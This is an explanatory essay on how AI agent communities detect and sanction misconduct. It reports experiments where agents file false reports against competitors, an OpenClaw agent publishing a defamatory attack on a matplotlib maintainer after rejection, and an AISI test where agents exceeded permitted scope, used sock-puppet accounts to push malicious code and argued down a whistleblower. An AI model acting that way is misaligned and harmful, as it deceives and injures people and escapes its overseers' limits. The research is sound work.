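| Chatbots | Answers the same request as a random opponent | A point if it gets more votes from five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
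| Fishery | Takes up to 100 fish from the lake | A point for each fish | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

The lake started with 3,000 fish, and those left after each round reproduced. If fewer than 100 remained, the fishery collapsed and nobody earned anything more. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. The agents knew the rules and could report one another in any round, giving a reason. The only penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing.

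Half the agents in each group were well behaved and half were not. In some groups, Ye and Steinhardt produced the badly behaved agents by fine-tuning (further training) existing models on bad advice and insecure computer code, which earlier research had found also makes models misbehave in unrelated tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the good agents in these groups on good advice and secure code. In other groups, they used prompts that told the bad agents to win at all costs. One version of the prompt gave only that instruction, another also hinted that reports could eliminate competitors, and a third openly told agents to use them that way.

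### False reports against rivals

At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told the bad agents to misuse reports. One decided to report Agent 58 because "their product seems to be a direct competitor to mine".

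In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents reported mostly accurately. Ye and Steinhardt think the agents were following their interests in all three settings. A marketing agent can win votes from any rival that is removed, whether or not the rival broke a rule. A fishing agent benefits most from removing agents that overfish, and overfishing breaks the rules.

Another possible reason for the accurate reports is that every agent in the fishery sees how many fish the others took, so violations are easier to recognise there than a deceptive claim about an unfamiliar product. Hiding the catches would show how much this matters. Visibility cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some marketing agents wrote that they were reporting rivals to reduce competition.

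In the fishery, agents prompted to win at all costs filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned agents, and most of the group was gone within three rounds. In the two markets, they filed modestly more false reports than good agents, and approached the fine-tuned agents' level only when the prompt hinted at misuse.

The main results also held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. False reporting increased when Ye and Steinhardt doubled the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, but did not increase with the number of competitors.

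Two details of the design may have affected these results. An AI judge decided which reports were false, and it missed 20% to 24% of the rule-breakers that a stronger judge found, so it must have counted some accurate reports as false. The chatbot agents were also instructed, in a single sentence, to think about their ranking and about whether their last opponent had broken a rule, which may have suggested a connection between the two. But the good agents had the same judge and instructions and filed few false reports.

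### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms, most of which repair a flaw in the one before.

1. **Naive** removes every agent that anyone reports, so a single lie can remove an honest competitor.
2. **Checked** has a small language model examine the target's visible behaviour over the last three rounds, and removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. However, the platform must pay for a check on every report, and a liar can try again next round at no loss.
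3. **Backfire** also removes the reporter if the check doesn't confirm the report. This gets rid of repeat liars, but it punishes one honest mistake as harshly as a series of lies.
4. **RepVote** gives each reporter a reputation based on its past reports, and pays less attention to reporters who are often wrong. Its weakness is that true reports can make up for false ones.
5. **EscRepVote** closes this gap by making each false report count for more than the last.

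Under RepVote, an agent that has filed v valid reports and f false ones has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. When an agent files a report, RepVote adds the agent's reputation to the target's suspicion score. It checks the target once this score reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. RepVote then adds the result to the record of every agent that reported the target and resets the suspicion score to zero.

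EscRepVote works the same way, but counts an agent's first false report as three, its second as six, its third as nine, and so on. The reputation becomes

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2).

Suppose an agent has filed 10 valid reports and 20 false ones. Under RepVote, its reputation is 12/33, or about 0.36, and two such agents can trigger a check together. Under EscRepVote, the 20 false reports count as 630, so its reputation is 12/643, or about 0.02, and triggering a check would take 36 such agents.

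A fixed penalty that counts every false report as three would lower the reputation only to 12/73, or about 0.16. Under a fixed penalty, an agent's reputation settles at a level that depends on the share of its reports that are false, regardless of how many it files. An escalating penalty eventually pushes the reputation of any agent that keeps filing false reports towards zero.

Unfortunately, this is also true of an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes. The table shows what happens to an agent that is wrong once in every 20 reports.

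| Reports filed | False reports | Reputation under RepVote | Reputation under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

By its 200th report, this agent can no longer trigger a check on its own, although it has been right 95% of the time. The checking model's errors make this worse, because a valid report that it rejects counts against the reporter. A 15-round simulation is probably too short to reveal the problem, but a real platform could run for years.

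European law is more lenient towards people. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires online platforms to stop processing reports from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must give a warning first, and the suspension lasts for a reasonable period. EscRepVote could similarly stop penalising old mistakes, although liars would then regain influence too.

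### No mechanism wins everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt tested the mechanisms in 12 situations, pairing each of the three settings with each of four kinds of bad agent (one fine-tuned, and three given different prompts). A good mechanism removes many rule-breakers and few rule-followers. The researchers measured this with a single score, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random and higher is better.

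| Mechanism | Times first | Times first or second | Lowest score | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 1.36 |
| Checked | 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2.17 |
| Backfire | 5 | 6 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 3.03 |
| RepVote | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 7.65 | 2.58 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 11 | 1.77 | 4.47 | 2.76 |

Backfire came first most often and had the highest average. All five of its wins came against agents whose prompts hinted at or called for misuse. Such agents file so many false reports that Backfire soon removes them. But Backfire did worse than random removal among the fine-tuned chatbots, because it also removes good agents when the checking model or the agents themselves make a mistake.

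EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report. It only gives that agent's later reports less weight, and the agent stays until others report it for breaking a rule. This can be slow, but it protects good agents who file false reports by mistake. Backfire might work better for a platform that knows its bad agents will file many false reports. EscRepVote is a reasonable choice when a platform doesn't know what to expect, because its performance was never close to random.

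The exact rankings are less certain. Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote again with the same settings but four random seeds instead of eight. Its score rose from 2.76 to 3.40 in one marketing test and fell from 3.93 to 3.13 in one chatbot test. Many of the gaps between first and second place are smaller than these changes.

Reputation also reduced checking, but not reliably. EscRepVote needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 situations, and up to 71% more in the other four.

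In Ye and Steinhardt's experiment, reputation weighting worked by filtering out bad reports. They suggest that it also deters false reports, but the experiment doesn't show this. Agents could see who had been banned but not whose reports had passed a check, so a liar had no direct way of knowing that its reputation had fallen. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, including sanctions that grow with repeated violations. No agent in its simulations reached the first level of sanctions, partly because the reputation system had already reduced the influence of those that misbehaved, so the simulations also leave open whether the sanctions deter misbehavior.

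### Keeping honest reporters willing

Penalties for false reports may also discourage honest ones. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) gave 18 trading agents a court. An agent that complained of being cheated paid 1 point, then received 3 if the court agreed or lost another 2 if the court rejected the complaint. Complaining was therefore worthwhile if the chance of winning was above 60%. The court decided cases from a public record of trades, so real victims should have won nearly every time.

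The agents still rarely complained. Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned an average of 852 points each in the market with the court and 1,209 in a market with no enforcement. They did best, at 1,556, with a free mediator that carried out trades for both sides so that neither could cheat. Ng and Shen blame the fee and the risk of a fine for the court's failure. But they ran each market only once. The market with the court was also well behind in the first 50 rounds, before they had added any agents designed to cheat, so the court's failure to stop cheats cannot fully explain the lower earnings.

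A platform could instead reward accurate reports. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves that this can work if the platform compares each agent's report with what others report at the same time. Suppose three marketing agents see the same deceptive advertisement. Each can expect the other two to mention it, whereas an agent that invents a violation has less reason to expect agreement. If the reward for matching is large enough, an agent can't gain by reporting falsely. The proof assumes that the other agents are truthful, so it doesn't cover groups that lie together. It also assumes that the agent wants the reward.

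### Why a sanction has to matter to the agent

Penalties depend on a similar assumption, which can fail, as it did with one agent in a simulated town. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten agents built on xAI's Grok model in a town where they could talk, work, vote, and commit crimes such as theft and intimidation. Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction.

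Across ten runs, the agents committed 272 crimes. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of them and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Each agent acts once an hour, so the offender typically broke the rules again on its next turn. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run.

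Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Witnesses in this town therefore had a good reason not to report crimes, like eBay buyers who feared that leaving a negative rating would get them one in return.

In general, the threat of a sanction deters an agent if

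p × S ≥ G,

where p is the chance that a violation leads to the sanction, S is the agent's loss from it, and G is the agent's gain from the violation. What counts as a loss or a gain depends on the agent's goals. If an agent wants conflict and a sanction brings more of it, S may be zero or even negative. Catching the agent more often would then not help.

This may not have been Anchor's reason, because an agent that cared only about influence would also have kept intimidating people. Intimidating someone earned 80 points of influence in the town, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported only a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points even if every accurate report led to a sanction. To make intimidation unprofitable, agents would have had to report at least 38% of crimes, with every report proven.

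An earlier experiment in the same town is better evidence that Anchor didn't care about influence. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues made influence worthless, crime fell in three pairs of runs and rose in the other three. To settle the question, they could make the sanction large enough to outweigh the gain and see whether Anchor stops, or change the goal in Anchor's profile without changing the sanction.

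The other nine agents may have responded to the threat. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses, and 11 when a signed record of every action made proof certain. Their instructions also told them how certain proof was, so the warning itself may have reduced crime. With only five runs of each kind, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

Sanctions seem to work better on agents that want what the sanction takes away. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets with two firms and two products, and told the agents running the firms to maximise profit. The firms could earn more by each taking over one product instead of competing on both. Severe collusion of this kind occurred in 50% of runs. Adding a written ban to the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. An automated regulator that issued warnings, then fines,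 then suspensions reduced it to 5.6% of runs.

A fine reduces the profit these agents were pursuing. But the regulator also sent each firm a notice every round about its status and how to return to good standing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test the notices without the fines, so the notices may account for some of the improvement.

Even agents that lose points when punished don't always behave better. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested small open-weight models in another common-pool game. Letting players pay to punish others raised contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data to compare. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, though agents may also have punished more because contributions were falling.

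Human workers usually care about sanctions, but an AI agent's goals come from its training and instructions, which the other members of a group may be unable to see. The group therefore can't assume that a fine will affect the agent.

### Blocking the act, and who controls the block

A platform can avoid this problem by making violations impossible. Ye and Steinhardt's removals worked this way, since a removed agent can do no more harm, whatever its goals. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, software blocked all 124 attempted crimes across the eight runs that used it. Anchor made 109 of those attempts.

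But software can block only the actions its designers have listed. The town's agents could still insult or mislead one another with ordinary messages. In one run that capped each type of crime, agents reached the limit for intimidation and then started punching people. Sanctions are still necessary for conduct that someone must judge before a platform can identify it.

Whoever runs the platform can also misuse it. In a final experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the town. They programmed this host to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and accuse innocent agents. The host upheld all 55 of its false reports and rejected all 42 complaints against its own side. When the other organisations kept copies of the record and checked every action and report themselves, none of the same 55 false reports succeeded.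 The researchers designed the record-keeping system they were testing, and this outcome follows directly from its rules. The experiment therefore illustrates the danger of a dishonest host but doesn't show how often one would appear. An honest host prevented crime as well as the shared record-keeping did.

More surprisingly, agents from the other two organisations kept complaining to the dishonest host even though it rejected every complaint. They filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected the victims to stop once they saw that complaints achieved nothing. Nobody proposed expelling any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers, by contrast, would have stopped supporting a guild that never ruled in their favour.

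## AI agents in open online communities

Researchers running a simulated town or market decide which agents take part and can read everything the agents write. Since early 2026, agents have also been acting on public websites, where the people they meet often can't tell who runs them. Many of these agents run on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant on the user's own computer. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, OpenClaw began as a weekend project in November 2025 and became the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site where programmers share and review code.

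### Complaints on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums called submolts. *MoltNet* (2026) looked for sanctions there after some agents began trading a home-made digital token by posting blocks of code, which spread into forums on other subjects. Of the 30 forums that received and discussed these posts, 21 contained at least one complaint, as did 30 of the 60 forums that discussed the trading without receiving any of the posts.

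Complaints in forums where the traders had not posted look like third-party punishment, although the agents complaining may have seen the posts in other forums. With so few forums, the gap between 70% and 50% could be due to chance. Both figures leave out forums where nobody discussed the trading, so they probably overstate how often agents objected.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined replies to posts that instructed other agents. Risky instructions were more likely than others to get replies that appealed to a norm. Such replies can warn readers even if the original poster ignores them. The study leaves open whether the replies changed anyone's later behaviour.

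It is also unclear how many of the objectors were agents acting on their own. Shambaugh's February 2026 blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, cites an early Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. Some may have typed posts themselves, and others may have told an agent what to write. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* treats the site as free of human participants, so if the estimate is even roughly right, some of the enforcement it reports may have come from people.

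Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that agents with little autonomy form a society of their operators rather than of agents. They say an agent society needs individual goals, shared rules, autonomy, and lasting, large-scale interaction, and they think no system yet has all of these.

Shared habits are also weak evidence of rules. In *MoltNet*, a language model acting as a judge found signs of a norm in 406 of 861 clusters of posts. But agents that share an underlying model may write alike without anyone requiring it, and the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' debates copied habits that nobody enforced.

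### An agent attacks a maintainer

Anyone may read the code of open-source software and propose changes, which a *maintainer* accepts or rejects. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Low-quality contributions written with AI were taking up the volunteers' time, so the project required a human to be involved in any new code contribution and show that they understood it.

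In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make matplotlib faster. Willison (2026) notes in a blog post that the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Matplotlib reserves such tasks for beginners. Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the agent's request. He had spent longer describing and testing the improvement than he would have needed to make it himself, because he wanted a new contributor to learn from it.

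Rathbun then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The agent had searched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him, and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact. Willison records that it also told him on GitHub to "Judge the code, not the coder".

The agent and the project judged the refusal by different rules. By the agent's rule, only the code mattered, so turning an agent away was discrimination. Under matplotlib's rules, even excellent code from an agent was out of place because the task was meant to teach somebody. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth making, whoever wrote it.

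It is unclear how much a person directed the attack. The operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. They described a "social experiment" in which the agent fixed bugs, answered comments and wrote a blog with little supervision. When it told them about a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined its personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an "asshole".

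Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions to attack, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. His evidence includes a record showing that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. The regular activity is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could still have sent it a message during that time. Nobody has verified the operator's story or the personality file.

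### Reputation as a weapon

Gossip helps a group when it warns members about someone who is likely to treat them badly. Rathbun's post was framed as such a warning, but it pressured a maintainer to accept code he had refused. An agent can apply this pressure without a good reputation, as long as readers believe the story and think less of the target.

Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to the agent's post rather than to his own account of events or the GitHub discussion. This is an informal count by the person the agent attacked, but his explanation is plausible. He argues that an agent can make a dozen accusations in minutes, and few readers will spend an afternoon checking them.

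Shambaugh also had more to lose, because he works under his real name and a future employer, or an AI system screening applicants for one, might find the post. False claims can spread further when others report on them. The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

The threat of such attacks could do more harm than any one post. Like eBay buyers afraid of retaliation, maintainers who expect an attack whenever they refuse an agent have a reason to let doubtful code through, which would hurt the people who use the software. Shambaugh didn't give in, but he recognised at once that his critic was an agent and had time to publish a reply.

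### Rules for contributions by agents

Matplotlib's rule gives maintainers a person they can ask to explain the code, teach to improve it, or trust less next time. Shambaugh also tried to teach agents directly. He wrote his reply to Rathbun mostly for future agents that might read the page, in effect publishing a classification from which newcomers could learn what the project expects.

A rule against unsupervised agents also gives the agents, or their operators, a reason to hide that the agents are AI. Rathbun's profile made it fairly obvious that it was an AI agent, and Shambaugh closed its request partly for that reason. If it had passed for a human beginner, he might have reviewed the code. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment with a similar incentive, in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bots were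 better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people didn't know their partner was a bot.

A record of past contributions is becoming less informative as well. Alexander (2026), another open-source maintainer, says he receives many more proposed changes and security reports than before, often with AI-generated analysis or fixes. He suspects a substantial share comes from people who want a more impressive GitHub profile, since recruiters use these profiles to screen candidates. Like inflated ratings on eBay, a long list of contributions is then weaker evidence about the person behind it. OpenClaw's maintainers have also faced a surge of proposed changes and have been rethinking how they decide which contributors to trust.

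### Reviewers who did not exist

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw a more serious deception in July 2026. It had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times on a simulated network, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the agents had internet access and that the developers' filters against hacking were off. In ten runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations that the exercise did not permit. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

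In the worst case, described in The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, the agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several accounts to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The agent used one account to say it had reviewed the code and found no malware, and another to thank the first for its supposedly independent review.

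SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the bystander who noticed the attack as Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas. He warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent, posing as two other users, then argued in detail that he was wrong, according to the Reuters story excerpted in OODA Loop's *How a Texas student blew the whistle*. Demir persisted, and the maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the attempt had caused harm.

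False identities are damaging because a maintainer relies on reviewers being different people. Suppose a careful reviewer approves 90% of safe changes and 10% of malicious ones. One approval multiplies the odds that a change is safe by nine, and two independent approvals multiply them by 81. Two approvals from the author's own fake accounts shouldn't change the odds, because the author would have written them whether or not the change was safe.

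The damage continues after the maintainer discovers the fraud. Suppose she now thinks that any unfamiliar reviewer has a 50% chance of being a fake that approves everything. She should then expect such a reviewer to approve 95% of safe changes and 55% of malicious ones, so each approval raises the odds that a change is safe by a factor of only 1.7. Honest reviewers become much less useful to her. The loss falls mainly on newcomers, because she can still rely on reviewers she has known for years. Newcomers bear the same kind of loss wherever people can easily take a new name.

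Fake accounts can also discourage people from enforcing a rule. Readers of the discussion saw Demir outnumbered two to one, and a less confident student might have apologised and left.

Several agents also sometimes share one account. During AISI's test, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts, so anyone who judged such an account by its history would have been judging several agents.

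### Knowing that an act is wrong and doing it anyway

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI investigated this and wanted to know how far the model's failure to respect limits had contributed to the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The researchers replayed the episode with a simulated internet and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

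The more of this evidence Mythos 5 had, the more often it said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue its task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Five of the other six models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

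Mythos 5 often gave poor justifications for its actions. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but human programmers who use such tools keep the same kind of file.

The maintainer in the replay was simulated, so a model that privately suspected this would have been right. That makes the attacks harder to interpret, but it doesn't fully explain why the same model said a real person would be harmed. The simplest reading is that Mythos 5 had some normative competence but lacked normative compliance. It could identify the limit when asked but did not keep to it while pursuing a difficult goal. A test that only asked models which acts a community would condemn could therefore overstate how well they would behave.

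### Who bears the sanction

Complaints on Moltbook were made against accounts. In February 2026, an operator needed only an unverified X account to open a Moltbook account, so losing a good reputation there may not have mattered much to anyone.

After a refusal and a great deal of public criticism, Rathbun apologised but kept proposing changes to other projects. An OpenClaw agent starts each session afresh and relies on files for its memory and personality, so criticism can affect its later conduct only if the agent or its operator records the lesson in those files. Rathbun's operator told it to "act more professional". Shambaugh later asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

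The operator lost an experiment and stayed anonymous, while Shambaugh, who had followed his project's rules, had to spend hours defending his name. He had found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, because he thought a witch hunt would do no good.

Ars Technica, by contrast, had a reputation to protect. It withdrew its article and admitted that the quotations were fabricated, and its reporter apologised. More than 1,300 comments followed, many presumably from readers whose trust it needed. Licensed professions have stronger sanctions. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that if agents started taking actuaries' exams for them, the profession would quickly identify and discipline the people responsible.

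In the AISI case, GitHub suspended the fake accounts, according to a Reuters story republished by Carrier Management (2026). AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert. These steps protected other people, but they would not change Mythos 5's later behavior unless Anthropic used the episode in training.

AISI faced a heavier sanction because it admitted its part. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI said it would tighten internet access and monitor tests as they run. Demir had assumed he was arguing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him. If the operator had wanted to stay hidden, the only sanction might have been against a few disposable accounts.

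Lee and colleagues' distinction between agents and operators suggests that in simple cases, where an agent only carries out instructions, the operator is the real member of the community and should bear the sanction. Rathbun's operator had delegated much more than that, and defended themselves partly by saying how little they had supervised the agent. If a community accepted this excuse, every operator would have a reason to supervise less. Shambaugh instead wants rules that make agents identifiable and hold their operators liable.

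## Proposed institutions for AI agents in commerce

The people who dealt with MJ Rathbun and the fake reviewers had to improvise. Researchers have proposed institutions that would set rules in advance for what agents may do when they trade, in a form that software can look up. Agents have already begun to spend money. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), an article for Nordic merchants, reports that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July 2026. Shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse agent, and purchases averaged more than $200.

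### A purchasing agent with three problems

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell imagine an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. It buys hundreds of products from perhaps thousands of possible suppliers, so constant human supervision would be expensive. The retailer has told it to go by price, quality and each supplier's record of keeping contracts. Then it meets three problems:

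- A local elected official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier. In one version the supplier opposed the official's re-election, and in another it faces an allegation of unfair labour practices.
- A supplier that won a small claims judgment against the retailer over unpaid bills wants its money before it delivers the next order.
- A supplier that has been delivering late offers to send money to the agent's own cryptocurrency wallet in return for a new contract.

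The retailer's instructions don't cover any of this. Adding "take no bribes" would help only a little, because the late supplier might instead offer a lower price, which is ordinary business, or offer to tell a regulator falsely that a competitor's products are unsafe. The official's reason for the request also matters. It may be right to drop a supplier over proven labour abuses, but dropping one for backing the wrong candidate helps the official punish an opponent. Even an agent with a good deal of normative competence would struggle, because the community may not have settled some of these questions.

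### Four places to look for an answer

The essay proposes adapting three existing kinds of institution and creating a new one, the Model Specification Institution. It includes little about penalties, so the last column of the table is partly an extrapolation from how similar institutions work today.

| Institution | Who decides | What the agent asks | What it gets back | If it ignores the answer |
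|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | An outside body that checks agents | Does this supplier's agent hold a valid certificate, and for what? | A signed statement, or notice that the authority has revoked it | The retailer bears the risk, and may lose its own certificate |
| Reputation network | Past trading partners | How has this supplier treated others? | Ratings or a record of past deals | The retailer bears the risk, and others may rate it down |
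| Registry of prohibited material | A body that examines and lists files | Is this file on the list? | A match or no match | A platform or regulator may act |
| Model Specification Institution | A jury, citizens' assembly or expert panel | Would it be acceptable to do this? | A ruling, or a prediction of one | The retailer may lose its membership or, if the rule is law, face legal penalties |

Certificate authorities verify the identity of websites. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI agent's certificate could also state which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, and how it handles confidential data. Suppose a supplier's agent offers a bribe to a retailer's agent, which reports it, and the authority confirms the report. The authority would revoke the certificate of the supplier's agent, and other buyers' agents would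 see this the next time they check. But buyers' agents would also need proof that they are dealing with the same software the authority examined, which current certificates don't provide.

Certificates can also mislead. TRUSTe, now TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than others. Suppose 80 of 100 agents are honest and 40 of those seek a certificate, while 18 of the 20 dishonest agents seek one to reassure their victims. If the authority checks nothing, 31% of certified agents are dishonest, compared with 5% of uncertified agents. If it catches nine out of ten dishonest applicants, 4% of certified agents are dishonest.

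A reputation network is more useful for the unpaid judgment, where the retailer is at fault. Other suppliers' agents could see that it owes money under a court order and ask for higher prices or payment in advance. Suppose the retailer owes $5,000 and buys $1 million of goods a year. If suppliers charge it 1% more, refusing to pay costs it $10,000 a year. Its agent could work this out and tell the retailer's staff. Others may also avoid the agent itself if it is known for taking bribes or ignoring court orders. But reputation networks are still open to false complaints, like those the marketing agents filed against their rivals.

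The third institution is modelled on the registries that platforms use to find images of child sexual abuse. An organisation such as Thorn computes a *hash*, a short string of characters, from each known image, and platforms compare these hashes with those of files on their own systems. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suggest that similar registries could help agents that rely on social media posts to choose suppliers. Suppose the official attaches a photograph of children working in the supplier's factory. If the photograph matches an entry in a registry of known fabrications, the agent has good reason to discount it. The absence of a match means little, because the registry contains only files that somebody has already examined. If the registry uses cryptographic hashes, a copy with even a slight edit won't match. A registry doesn't help with the bribe, because the bribe arrives in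 a new message.

### Juries that software can consult

A Model Specification Institution would work as follows:

1. A community uses its own selection rules to bring together a citizens' assembly, jury, expert panel or oversight board. AI developers don't choose the members.
2. The members write a Model Specification Document that sets out the standards.
3. The institution produces examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and a reward model that developers can use to train agents.
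4. It also runs an API, a service that other software can query, so that agents can ask about unclear cases while they work.

Suppose a retailers' trade association sets up such an institution, with a document that commits members to keeping political pressure out of purchasing. If the official objects to the supplier's politics, the agent can find the answer in the document. An allegation of unfair labour practices is harder, because the agent needs to know whether a court has confirmed it and whether the labour rule itself is in dispute. The agent sends the question to the API, which either puts it to a human jury or predicts what a jury would decide. The institution keeps checking its predictions against real verdicts.

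Prediction makes the system fast enough for software. If agents send 1,000 questions a day and the predictor is confident about 950 of them, juries could hear the other 50. They should also hear a random sample of the 950, since even confident predictions can be wrong.

For the unpaid judgment, a state could run an API that confirms whether a court order is valid. The agent could then pay, or alert the retailer's staff if it has no authority to pay. Licensed lawyers could supply examples that help agents classify less obvious conduct, such as a transfer to a cryptocurrency wallet.

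Retailers would be free to join or leave the trade association's institution. They might join because trading partners value membership, or because joining costs less than supervising each agent themselves. A community could make other standards compulsory by law, much as governments require banks to refuse services to criminals.

The essay doesn't report a trial of any such institution, and a trial would have to deal with two weaknesses. First, an agent has to recognise that it has a question. If it treats the late supplier's money as an ordinary discount, it won't consult anyone. Second, the API relies on the facts the agent gives it, so an agent that wanted the bribe could call it a "rebate" and get permission. The institution would therefore need a way to check the facts, as a court does, as well as the clear, stable and neutral rules that the merchants' guild needed.

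### What a record should attach to

All these institutions need to know whose conduct they are judging. Suppose the retailer's agent takes the bribe and gets a bad rating. The retailer can delete the agent and start an identical one with a clean record. It can change the agent's model or instructions, and then the rating describes software that no longer exists. It may also be running 50 copies of the agent, only one of which took the bribe.

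Chan and colleagues propose giving each *agent instance*, one running copy of an AI agent with its own user, tools and memory, an ID that carries its certificates. A separate step, *identity binding*, confirms the identity of a person or company and links it to the instance or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to someone answerable for it.

A record of the instance helps a supplier predict how that copy will behave, but the retailer can abandon the copy. A record of the retailer deters misconduct more strongly because the company will still want to trade next year, but it reveals less about any one agent, so trading partners probably need both. An ID could also link an agent to any helper agents it creates, so that the retailer couldn't have a temporary helper collect the bribe and then delete the helper.

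Binding an agent to a company only partly solves the problem, because a dishonest trader can close the company and open another, though registering a company takes more effort than copying software.

Identity binding also puts privacy at risk. Criminals could use leaked IDs to find valuable targets, and people who fear exposure may be less willing to blow the whistle. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and reveal it only when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They accept that some uses of agents may not justify identity binding.

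### Identity schemes in late 2026

Agents can already prove some things about themselves. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes several systems in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every request it sends to a website, so the site can tell it from an impostor. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the computing environment where it runs, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. Most identity systems for agents build on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons, according to a survey in *Binding Agent ID* (2025).

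*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tools leave a "legal attribution gap". The tools can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it to act. A supplier could confirm that an order came from the retailer's agent and still not know whether the agent had authority to sign a five-year contract. Blycha and colleagues want an independent registry that ties every agent to an identified person or company, with software that checks each act against the relevant contracts and laws and can withdraw the agent's authority.

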